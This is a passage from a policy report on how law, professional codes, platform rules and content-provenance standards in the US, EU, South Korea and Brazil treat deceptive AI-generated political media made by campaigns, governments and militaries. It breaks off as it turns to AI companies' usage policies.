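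An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing some participants several official fakes and explaining how reporters exposed them. All participants would then watch a real video that an official calls fake. The researchers would need to include denials by the government that made the fakes and by an unrelated politician. If only the unrelated politician benefited, the official fakes would have spread doubt that the government itself could no longer exploit.

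### Pledges and professional codes

Professional bodies could punish deception even when voters don't. In May 2023, the AAPC's board condemned deceptive AI content as inconsistent with the association's code of ethics. The AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) reports a consensus that campaigns need to disclose generative content, but no agreement on how. It is based on a survey of 200 current or former members and 15 interviews.

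The association's members therefore say that disclosure is right, but the association has told them in its newsletter that disclosure can hurt their clients. A consultant who discloses may lose work to one who doesn't. Consultants' views also differ by party. In a 2026 AAPC survey that FiftyPlusOne describes, 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones considered it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not tell the public. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68%, 56% and 41%.

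Even among Republicans, then, only a minority defended a fully AI-made ad without disclosure. The norm against it clearly did not stop the practice. But the 2026 ads don't prove that the other Republicans acted against their beliefs, because many of the ads used AI for only some scenes and a few firms may have made a large share of them.

It may also weaken as AI becomes routine. In the foundation's survey, consultants who used AI daily viewed its role in the 2024 election positively by a net 23 percentage points, while non-users viewed it negatively by a net 56. The foundation suggests that experience reduces fear. But consultants who already liked AI were also more likely to use it daily, so the survey can't measure how much experience changed anyone's mind.

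Many campaigns have no AI rules of their own. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 53% of respondents used AI to generate material for ads, while 33% had no AI policy. Digital marketing experts interviewed for Woolley and Trauthig's *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (2024) had also described AI as a core campaign tool whose use was "ungoverned".

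Judging whether the consultants' code is enforced would require a record of complaints, investigations and penalties, including private warnings. The number of members who endorse disclosure doesn't show this. A professional code also has limited reach, since a super PAC can still hire an expelled consultant, and a campaign can make a deepfake without a consultant. A federal regulator imposed the best-known penalty against a political consultant over AI, a $6 million fine for the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

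## What the law lets campaigns, governments and militaries do

The consultant Steve Kramer was fined $6 million over the fake Biden calls for disguising the number they came from, not for imitating the president. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of separate state charges in June 2025. No federal law deals specifically with AI in campaign ads, and the consumer protection rules applied to TruHeight cover only commercial deception. Other state, federal and foreign rules cover some of what these leave out, but most apply to one kind of institution and exempt another.

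### State election laws

By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Most of these laws require a disclaimer. Maryland and Texas ban realistic impersonation meant to deceive voters, while Montana and Virginia give the person depicted a right to sue similar to a trademark owner's. In most states, a depicted candidate can sue the ad's sponsor, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the ban.

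Even a ban on deepfakes may not apply for most of a campaign. The Texas law covers deepfake videos published in the 30 days before an election, so it did not apply to the Citizens for Sanity ads against James Talarico that were already online in June.

The FPPC's *Political Advertising Disclosures* (2025), a chart from California's campaign finance regulator, lists when ballot-measure ads by parties and candidates' committees must include the disclaimer "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". It is required if AI made the whole ad and a reasonable person would wrongly think it authentic, or if AI changed real material enough to give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of it. Cropping and colour edits don't require the disclaimer.

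The chart also lists an exception for images on a committee's own social media page. Such images need no label if staff time was the only cost, unless the account exists purely for advertising. This exception matters more now that an employee with an image generator can make a convincing fake in minutes.

### Oregon's first test

Oregon's 2024 law requires disclosure when a depiction shows events that did not occur and "a reasonable person would believe" it shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct. The law exempts satire and parody. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes the first investigations under it.

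One concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in May. He had posted unlabelled AI videos of Janelle Bynum, the Democrat who held the seat. In one, she hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, she has claws and Governor Tina Kotek has glowing red eyes as the two terrify children. A Democratic candidate from a different district complained. If investigators find a violation, they can go to court, where Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000. The investigation was still open in July.

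Lockwood defends the videos as satire and says they are too outrageous for anyone to believe. This is convincing for the one with claws, but he also posted an AI scene of rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland, which a viewer could more easily mistake for news footage. The law may not cover that scene, however, if it shows no identifiable person.

The state's other investigation concerns a candidate for county commissioner who may have used AI images of herself. Nobody was attacked in them, but the law's wording doesn't require an injured opponent, so it can cover believable self-promotion as well as attacks.

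### The constitutional obstacle

California went further in 2024 with AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive content likely to harm a candidate and let anyone who received it sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a synthetic Kamala Harris voice, challenged the law at once. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

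California argued that the law applied only to content a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, and that it allowed labeled satire. Its expert added that deepfakes spread too fast and are too memorable for corrections to counter them. Mendez agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by its content, so the state must also choose the least restrictive way to achieve its aim.

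The law failed that test. It punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, without requiring proof that anybody had believed it, and it let almost any viewer sue a satirist. The required label was also a burden. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, quotes the ruling that such a label would "kill the joke" and says the required text was too large to fit on his videos.

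Mendez also objected to the law's exemptions. Candidates could post deceptive fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, while other people had no such option unless they were making satire. The law did not cover fakes that helped a candidate. A legislature could remove this bias by covering them too, but the law would then restrict even more speech.

The ruling suggests some narrower laws. One would cover only false statements about when, where or how to vote, so it would apply to almost none of the 2026 attack ads. Another would allow only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. Mendez also pointed to existing remedies such as defamation. One of the usual difficulties for a politician who sues is proving that the defendant knew the statement was false, but a campaign that made a deepfake can hardly deny knowing that the scene was false. The case would still probably continue past the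 election.

Mendez objected to California's law on several grounds besides satire, so a better satire exemption might not have saved it. Wiley Rein's alert gives only the lack of satire exemptions as the reason courts overturned the laws in California and Hawaii. California appealed in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez had also struck down a companion law requiring platforms to remove deepfakes.

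Minnesota has had more success so far. Its law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media within 90 days of an election with intent to influence voters, according to the newsletter article *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. The state's best argument is that the knowledge and intent requirements protect people who share a fake by mistake. Opponents answer that the threat of prosecution will also deter lawful political speech, and that cautious platforms will remove too much.

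The courts have mostly avoided that disagreement, leaving Minnesota's deepfake law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to block the law while Kohls and a state legislator challenged it, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). In X's separate case, the judge put the company's constitutional claims on hold, then rejected its argument that a federal law shielding websites overrides Minnesota's. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that X had not shown it was likely to break the law, because it had no evidence that it spreads deepfakes with the required intent.

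### Federal election and broadcasting rules

In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on AI, saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Under that ban, candidates and their agents may not pose as another candidate's campaign in a way that damages it. Ken Paxton's staff would probably violate the ban if they sent voters a cloned Talarico message that claimed to come from Talarico's campaign. An ad that shows a fake Talarico but carries Paxton's name probably doesn't violate it, because viewers can see who is behind the ad.

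This part of the ban doesn't apply to super PACs unless they act as a candidate's agent, but another part forbids anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. The commission needs at least four members to enforce the ban, and it fell below that number in May 2025.

The Communications Act also protects candidates by barring stations from censoring the candidate ads they carry. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a person attacked in such an ad can't sue the station for defamation. If Paxton bought airtime for the Bible ad, a station could not refuse it for being false, but it could reject Front Line Action's ad against Abdul El-Sayed because the rule does not cover outside groups.

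The rule exists for a good reason, which is to stop station owners from deciding which candidates voters hear. But it also requires stations to broadcast a candidate's deepfake, even though they can reject one from a super PAC. In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed that stations tell viewers when a political ad contains AI content. Brendan Carr, who opposed the proposal, became the commission's chairman six months later.

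### The ban on spending public money on propaganda

Most of these rules concern campaign messages. Federal agencies are limited mainly in what they may spend money on. Since 1951, Congress has banned spending federal money on "publicity or propaganda" within the United States without its authorisation, according to Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, applies the ban to material that is purely partisan, glorifies an agency or official, or hides the government's role.

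The law review article *A Fish Out of Water* notes that the GAO judges covert propaganda by whether an agency's role is clear, not by the message's content or accuracy. In 2015 it faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for a social media campaign in which supporters posted a message that didn't identify the agency as its author. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared under the White House's name, and it did not obviously glorify an official or support a party. The ban can therefore miss a fake that the government publishes openly, even though it can apply to a truthful message whose source is hidden.

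The GAO also can't force the executive branch to accept its view. In May 2004 it found that the health department's prepackaged video news stories about a Medicare law were covert propaganda. Two months later, the Justice Department (2004) told the health department that the stories were legal. The following year the GAO ruled against the Education Department for paying the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote its policies. The Education Department disagreed, but the GAO stood by its finding, Education Week (2006) reports. Officials who knowingly break the spending law can face up to two years in prison, but the Justice Department would have to prosecute them.

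### The 2026 advertisements

A dispute before the midterms, over public money rather than AI, tested whether courts could do better. In September, ads praising President Trump began running nationwide with the notice "Paid for by the U.S. Government". One reused a spot from his 2024 campaign. Common Cause's *Complaint* (2026) says the White House budget office moved $20 million of border security money into a category for commemorative events, such as honouring officers who died on duty. The next day, Homeland Security signed a $20 million contract to broadcast the ads.

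Gore, Farley and Robertson (2026) report in *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* that the White House compared the ads to those of earlier administrations. A spokesperson also called the ads educational and said they couldn't be political because the president was not on the ballot. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC's Margaret Dylus-Yukins on Recent Political Ads Featuring the President* (2026) replies that Trump had told people to vote as if he were on it, and that neither of the first two ads had any apparent connection to a federal programme.

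On October 11 Judge Jennifer Rochon in New York ordered the government to cancel any remaining television ads (CBS News, *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads*, 2026). Two of the ads still aired hundreds of times after the deadline (Public Trust Tracker, *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms*, 2026). The Justice Department apologised and said Homeland Security had learned of the order late. On October 28 Judge Loren AliKhan in Washington found that the Democratic National Committee would probably succeed in showing that the spending broke the propaganda ban (Law360, *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*).

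After the election, both judges refused to block the ads for longer, but neither ruled that the ads were lawful. Rochon accepted that the problem could recur but found no imminent harm. *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads* (Swenson and Bedayn, 2026) quotes AliKhan as writing that the midterms had "come and gone". Reports conflict on how she viewed the merits. Public Trust Tracker says she found that the Democrats had not shown they were likely to win, while Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026) describes a footnote doubting the government's case.

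The courts shortened the campaign, which the GAO could not have done alone. But a government that starts its campaign late enough can reach voters before a judge acts, then argue after the vote that the danger has passed.

The Justice Department told Rochon that the White House employees who made the videos received their normal salaries, so there was "no diversion of appropriated funds". This argument matters more for AI content than for television ads, because if courts accept it, the ban will rarely apply to a fake that an employee makes with a cheap image generator and posts for free. Protect Democracy points out that the GAO has read similar restrictions the opposite way, so that any use of an agency's resources counts, even a retweet.

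### Foreign audiences and domestic ones

The propaganda ban applies only within the United States. A separate law bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda at home without specific legal authority. The State Department and the U.S. government's international broadcasters may let Americans see material they made for people abroad, but they may not use their funds to influence American opinion. Another law forbids any covert action "intended to influence" American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

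These limits depend on the intended audience. If a fake that a military aimed at Iranians reaches people in Ohio through a news website, the planners probably haven't broken the limits, even if they knew this might happen. A ban on all spillover would rule out almost any online operation, but a rule about intent gives planners little reason to prevent it.

Covert actions need the president's written approval, and the president must report them to Congress. The law exempts traditional military activities from these requirements, so a military influence campaign may go ahead on ordinary military orders. Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate, usually in secret, but citizens can't complain to them about a false account if they never learn that it belonged to the Pentagon.

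### Can the person in the picture sue?

Levy Armstrong would find it much harder to sue over her altered photograph than Talarico would over a campaign's deepfake. When somebody sues a federal employee for something done as part of the job, the government can generally take the employee's place as defendant. Congress has allowed many injury claims against the government but not claims for libel, slander or misrepresentation, so a court would normally dismiss a defamation case. Presidents are also immune from damages for their official acts.

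A constitutional claim would require more than a damaged reputation. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that police did not violate a man's right to due process by sending shopkeepers a flyer that called him an "active shoplifter", although no court had convicted him. A plaintiff must show that the government also took away something else, such as a job or a legal right. Levy Armstrong could argue that the picture threatened her right to a fair trial, but she would need evidence that it affected the proceedings.

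State election laws wouldn't help her either, because she wasn't a candidate. Her realistic options were in the criminal case, where a defendant can ask the judge to question jurors about what they have seen, move the trial, or restrict what officials say. These measures protect the trial but don't compensate her or correct the picture for the people who saw it.

### The European Union's disclosure duty

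Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally, including public authorities, to disclose that a deepfake they make with it is artificial. The Act's definition covers realistic false content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, so a ministry would have to label a realistic AI-generated scene of an invented crowd in a real square. Obvious satire and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work.

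The duty to label deepfakes has applied since August 2, 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed giving some makers of AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not propose more time for institutions that publish deepfakes. Fidesz's videos of Péter Magyar came out before the duty began, but today the party would have to label the one in which he appears to call for pension cuts.

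The Act's disclosure rule has two large exceptions. Police and prosecutors need not disclose a deepfake if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. This makes sense, since a labelled fake would be useless in an undercover operation. The Act also doesn't apply at all to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A defence ministry that uses the same generator to make battlefield decoys and recruitment videos may have to label the videos, because the system's use is no longer exclusively military.

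National authorities enforce the duty and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for large firms, whichever is higher). Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A government could therefore be legally required to label its deepfakes but face no fine for failing to do so.

### Stricter rules in South Korea and Brazil

South Korea bans realistic AI-made campaign content in the 90 days before an election, even if it is labeled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. Before that period, campaigns may use such content if they disclose it. The "AI Yoon" that answered voters' questions in 2022 would probably be illegal today in the 90-day period, although it deceived hardly anyone.

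The country's National Election Commission acted on 388 deepfake posts before the April 2024 parliamentary election and on more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. Most cases ended in requests to delete the post, not prosecutions. The increase could reflect better generators, more thorough searching or both. The threat of prison did not stop people from posting deepfakes, though they might have posted more without it.

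In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court banned campaigns from using synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's voice or image to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person consents or is fictitious, so it could cover both India's dubbed speeches and Fidesz's invented soldier. Other AI content needs a label. Judges can cancel a candidacy or remove a winner from office, but in the 2024 municipal elections they mostly relied on takedown orders and fines. These come faster than an American defamation verdict because Brazil has special courts for elections. The drawback is that judges decide what candidates may publish during a campaign.

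### Who must comply and who enforces the rules

| Actor | Rule | Main exemption | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US campaigns and outside groups | State disclaimer laws and bans | Satire; in some states, ads published long before the vote | Depicted candidates, state officials |
| US federal candidates | No posing as a rival's campaign | Most outside groups | Federal Election Commission |
| US broadcasters | No censoring of candidates' ads | Outside groups' ads | Federal Communications Commission |
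| US federal agencies | No unauthorised spending on propaganda at home | Ordinary public information; foreign audiences | GAO, Congress, sometimes courts |
| US military and intelligence services | No propaganda or covert action aimed at Americans | Foreign audiences, even with spillover | Inspectors general, Congress |
| Institutions in the EU | Disclosure of deepfakes | Authorised police work; military and national security uses | National authorities |
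| South Korean campaigns | No realistic AI content for 90 days before a vote | Labelled content before then | Election commission, prosecutors |
| Brazilian campaigns | No deepfakes that help or harm a candidate | Other AI content, with a label | Electoral courts |

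## How platform rules treat politicians and governments

Facebook, YouTube, X and TikTok can label, reject or remove Ken Paxton's Bible ad, whereas an American television station couldn't refuse it for being false. Each company writes its own rules, and most treat politicians and governments differently from other users in at least one respect.

### The rules compared

| Platform | Realistic fakes in ordinary posts | Political ads | Public-interest exception | Official accounts |
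|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Poster must disclose; Meta may label high-risk fakes (August 2026) | AI disclosure since January 2024; no political ads in the EU since October 2025 | Decided case by case (November 2024) | Fact-checkers don't rate politicians' statements (2024) |
| YouTube and Google Ads | Uploader must disclose (since March 2024) | AI disclosure since November 2023; no political ads in the EU (March 2026) | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context | Governments may run some information ads in the EU (March 2026) |
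| X | Banned if they may cause widespread confusion or serious harm (April 2025) | Allowed in the US since August 2023 | Officials' posts may stay up behind a notice (2019) | The exception covers only officials with large followings |
| TikTok | AI content needs a label (2024) | Banned (April 2025) | Similar to YouTube's | No ad features for politicians; separate penalties (2024) |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, mostly relies on labels. It requires users to disclose "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered", and may add its own label if the content creates a "particularly high risk" of misleading people about something important. It removes a fake only if the post breaks another rule, for example by putting somebody in immediate physical danger. A lifelike fake video of a political opponent saying something foolish will normally stay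 up.

X's written rules are stricter. Its *Authenticity* policy (2025) bans altered or fabricated media that a user has "shared as authentic" and that could cause "widespread confusion on public issues", among other harms. But X may do nothing if it can't reliably tell whether the media are misleading. X also seems to have dropped labels for misleading posts. Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) provided for them, but the 2025 penalties, which range from reduced visibility to suspension, don't include them. Yet X told the state in its *California Terms of Service Report* that it had merged its older policies into the new one without changing their wording, which is wrong unless it had already dropped the labels before the merger.

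Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) added a checkbox to its existing disclosure rules for election ads. Advertisers must tick it if an ad "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". Google's *Political content* explains that Google then adds a notice to some kinds of ad, and advertisers must add their own to the rest. Google relies on advertisers to be honest, and it gives at least seven days' warning before suspending an account for breaking this rule. A campaign that first breaks the rule in the week before an election therefore won't lose its account for this until after the vote, although Google can still reject the ad.

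TikTok doesn't accept political ads, and it announced that it would automatically switch off advertising features for politicians' and parties' accounts (TikTok, 2022). Under TikTok's *Government Agency Advertisers*, official bodies can still advertise "in limited circumstances", such as to promote vaccination. Parties can post ordinary videos for free. Under its April 2024 rules, TikTok could keep misinformation that might hinder an informed vote out of its main recommendation feed without deleting it (TikTok, 2024).

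### Why politicians get exceptions

Platforms that exempt politicians from some rules usually argue that voters should see what their leaders say. Axios' *Facebook to label newsworthy posts that otherwise break its rules* (2020) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as saying that "a handful of times a year" the company left up a rule-breaking post because its public interest value outweighed the risk. He ruled out exceptions for posts that might lead to violence or stop people from voting.

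Platforms also don't want to judge what politicians say in elections. According to Poynter (2022), Meta defended its refusal to fact-check politicians by arguing that political speech in mature democracies is already "the most scrutinized speech there is". In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end outside fact-checking for everyone in the United States. Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, arguing that people should be able to say on Facebook anything they can say on television or in Congress.

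Hungary's 2026 election showed why a company might prefer not to moderate politicians' posts. Euronews (2026) reports that the commentator Mario Nawfal alleged, without evidence, that Facebook was restricting Viktor Orbán's posts weeks before the vote. Polish and Hungarian outlets repeated the claim. If Meta had removed one of Orbán's AI videos, its accusers would have had a real example to cite.

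Critics reply that these exceptions protect the people whose falsehoods reach the largest audiences. Webb (2021), writing for the campaign group Media Matters, argued that Facebook's exemption from fact-checking let political leaders "get away with lying". The exception that Twitter (now X) introduced in June 2019 covered only officials and candidates with more than 100,000 followers.

The argument that voters should see what leaders say is much stronger for words than for realistic fakes. If a president lies in a speech, voters can at least judge the president for saying it. But a viewer who thinks the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong is real is misled about her and learns nothing about the White House. With a clear label, the viewer would learn that the White House had posted a fake, so the best reason for leaving such posts up is also a reason to label them.

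Meta rarely makes formal exceptions to its rules for newsworthy posts. Its *Our approach to newsworthy content* lists 44 exceptions in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. Three years earlier there were 68, with 13 for politicians, so politicians' share rose from 19% to 45% as the total fell. Meta says it doesn't presume that anything a politician says is newsworthy, and it weighs each post's public interest against the risk of harm. One exception allowed Ukraine's defence ministry to show a charred body behind a warning screen.

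Meta doesn't publish how many of these decisions involved AI, but a realistic political fake seldom needs an exception because the rules usually don't require its removal. Politicians also get less protection from fakes than other people. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) notes that the company removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults but not of adult public figures.

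### What the Oversight Board has decided

Meta's approach to labels comes largely from its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. The Board's ruling on a post is binding, but its policy recommendations are not.

In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, as she had asked. Somebody had looped the footage so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. At the time, Meta's ban on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they hadn't said. The Biden clip involved neither AI nor invented words, so the Oversight Board agreed in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) that it could stay up, but called the policy "incoherent". The policy would not have covered a still photograph like Levy Armstrong's either.

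The Oversight Board recommended that Meta extend its manipulated media policy to audio, to content showing people doing things they had not done, and to every method of editing. It also recommended that Meta label manipulated media instead of removing it if it broke no other rule. The Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* welcomed the company's promise to adopt all of these recommendations. Meta's *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (2024) agreed that providing context was now "the better way to address this content". The new policy covers far more fakes than the old one, but labelling is a milder response than removal.

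Meta's basic label is "AI Info". Two others, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are for content that could seriously mislead the public, and only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them. Neither of these two labels reduces how widely Meta's systems recommend a post, although users who try to reshare it may see a warning.

These labels help only if somebody at Meta looks at the post. In June 2025, a Facebook page pretending to be a news outlet posted an AI video of destruction in Haifa, Israel. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, and Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* concluded that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label. When Meta's policy team finally examined the video, it decided that too much time had passed for a label to be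 useful.

In November 2025, a Hungarian political page posted an AI-generated video of the politician Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) reports that 209 users complained. Meta told the Board that the video didn't merit a label, partly because it appeared "well in advance" of the election, then five months away, and partly because it seemed comic. The user then deleted the post, which ended the Board's review. Users can therefore delete a post to avoid a ruling that might embarrass an ally.

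EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, linked that video to a figure in Megafon, a group of pro-Fidesz influencers. It argued for labeling any fake that has a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. This standard would cover many more official and party fakes, but Meta would also have to make many more disputed judgments about satire.

One of the Board's most recent rulings, issued on September 17, 2026, concerned a deepfake of a Scottish Labour councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta had again thought the video seemed "intended for comedic effect". In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered its removal as hate speech against refugees. If the video had not attacked refugees, most members would have required only a "High Risk AI" label. One minority thought a label would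 be too restrictive, while another would have removed the video as misinformation because Meta applies so few labels. By the majority's reasoning, a fake that only made the councillor look foolish or corrupt would stay on Facebook.

Meta's Oversight Board ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board wants Meta to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

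Meta has been slow to explain its labels. In November 2025, Oversight Board members asked Meta to explain them publicly after reviewing a manipulated protest video about Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. Meta (2025) classed the request as "Work Meta Already Does". Four months later, the Board found that the only detailed public description of the three labels was in the Board's own decisions.

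None of these posts is known to have come from an official government account, so the Board has not had to decide whether to treat a ministry's fake more leniently, because voters should see what their government publishes, or more strictly, because voters are more likely to trust a ministry's posts.

### What platforms did in the main cases

YouTube and X treated the Republican Senate committee's video of Chuck Schumer differently. An NPR report carried by WYSO (2025) found that YouTube had added an "Altered or synthetic content" label, in addition to the committee's own small watermark. *Senate Republicans deepfaked Chuck Schumer, and X hasn’t taken it down* reported that X had neither removed the video nor added a warning as of October 17, 2025. X could argue that the watermark meant nobody had shared the video "as authentic", but that defence depends on viewers noticing the watermark.

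It wouldn't work for the arrest photograph, which had no watermark and which the White House posted as though it were real. News reports mention X users replying that the picture looked manipulated, but they don't mention X removing it or adding a warning. X also couldn't easily claim that it was unable to verify the change, because Kristi Noem had posted the other version on X half an hour earlier. X hasn't given a reason, but it may have thought the picture wouldn't cause widespread confusion, or it may not have wanted to correct the White House.

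PRISONBREAK is the simplest case under X's rules, which forbid using "manufactured identities" to deceive people and forbid groups of accounts from posting nearly identical material. X could have enforced these rules without deciding whether the Evin Prison video was fake or who paid for the network. But it had not replied to the Citizen Lab's list of accounts when the lab published its report.

X announced a rule on AI war videos in March 2026. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) reports that creators who post such videos without disclosing AI use lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, or permanently if they do it again. This could deter people who fake war footage for money, but a government running covert accounts for influence would lose nothing if those accounts weren't in the revenue programme.

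Twitter also appears to have once given military accounts special protection. In December 2022, The Intercept, citing internal company documents, reported that an official at US Central Command had sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts in July 2017. Twitter added a hidden tag that exempted them from some spam and abuse checks and made their posts easier to find. Some of the accounts later hid their connection to the military, and emails from 2020 suggest that Twitter executives knew about covert Pentagon accounts.

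The documents are good evidence that Twitter granted the exemption, but weaker evidence that it meant to protect secret propaganda, because at least some of the accounts were open about their affiliation when Central Command made its request. A lawyer for Twitter also ran the searches for The Intercept's reporter, so other relevant messages may be missing. Twitter did remove a set of Pentagon-linked accounts in 2022. Still, an exemption for a government's open accounts can end up protecting covert ones if nobody checks the accounts again.

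### How provenance data gets lost

Provenance data could in theory spare platforms much of this work. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Meta. A label should reach the viewer in four steps:

1. The AI generator attaches a signed record to the file stating that AI made it, and may also hide an invisible watermark in the image.
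2. Editing software adds each later change to the record and signs it again.
3. The platform reads the record when somebody uploads the file, and checks the signatures.
4. The platform keeps the record and shows viewers a label they can open for details.

The process can fail at each step. Some generators attach no record, and the Oversight Board cites a study that found these records, which C2PA calls Content Credentials, on only some of the output of Meta's own AI tools. Users can easily remove the data before posting, even just by taking a screenshot. When the Board examined the Haifa video, Meta's systems could automatically read the data only in still images, so video and audio were labeled only if the poster disclosed the use of AI or Meta's policy staff intervened. A platform may also read the data without showing them to viewers, so the Board asked Meta to make them visible.

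The Haifa video appears to have started on TikTok before spreading to Facebook, Instagram and X. Weeks later, the Board found several versions on Meta's platforms, all without a label. Even a small change, such as text added over the picture, may stop Meta's software from recognising a copy of content that fact-checkers have already rated.

X makes limited use of the data. Twitter helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative, a related industry group, in 2019, but left after Elon Musk bought the company. Under the March 2026 rule, X identifies undisclosed AI war videos from notes that users add to posts or from "meta data (or other signals)" left by AI tools (404 Media, 2026). X can then punish the creator, but viewers may still not see where the video came from. Removing the metadata also removes one of the signals X relies on.

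When few genuine pictures carry a camera's signed record, a missing record is only weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose that 10% of the dramatic pictures in a news feed are fake, that no fake carries a signed record, and that 5% of the genuine ones do. A picture without a record then has a 10.5% chance of being fake, barely above the original 10%. If 90% of genuine pictures carried a record, the chance would be 53%, and viewers would have good reason to be suspicious.

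An institution can also misuse a genuine provenance record. If the White House signed an altered photograph, the signature would prove who had published it but not that the woman in it had cried. Provenance data would be more useful on the original. If the camera that took Noem's version had signed it, the record could have shown which picture was older without depending on both happening to be online.

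### Political ads in the European Union

Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU by October 2025 rather than comply with a new regulation that took effect that month. It requires detailed information about who pays for political ads and whom they target. Google's ban covers ads "by, for or on behalf of a political actor", including parties, candidates and members of governments.

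The ban ended ads for which the platform verified the advertiser and showed who had paid, but campaigns can still post AI videos for free. Before Hungary's election, Orbán posted one in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gives orders to Magyar. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* quotes the accompanying message, which said that for now this was "only the work of artificial intelligence". Sympathetic influencers could spread similar material without the "Paid for by" line that Google requires on election ads elsewhere.

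The withdrawal of political ads may have made covert use more attractive, because a party that can't buy an ad can still pay an influencer, and the platform may never learn of the payment. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, found that Fidesz campaigned "almost exclusively on disinformation narratives" about Ukraine, the EU and Tisza. But Fidesz had strong reasons to campaign this way whatever the ad rules were, so the election doesn't show that the withdrawal caused a shift to covert use. To test that, researchers would need to compare paid and unpaid AI content from the same parties before and after October 2025, including payments to influencers.

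The withdrawal may also favour parties in power. Google still lets public authorities in the EU apply to run ads that give official information, as long as the ads aren't designed to influence a vote. A government could use such an ad to praise a new pension, but the opposition couldn't buy one to criticise it. Google would have to decide whether the government's ad was information or campaigning, a kind of judgment that platforms say they want to avoid.

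## How AI companies' usage policies treat institutional customers

A platform can act on a fake only after somebody uploads it, but the company whose model makes the fake can refuse the request or close the customer's account. In autumn 2026 two of the largest AI companies published new usage policies that differ on election campaigns. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still forbids mass campaign messaging even if it is honest, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allows it as long as it doesn't deceive anyone.

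### Banning campaigns or banning deception

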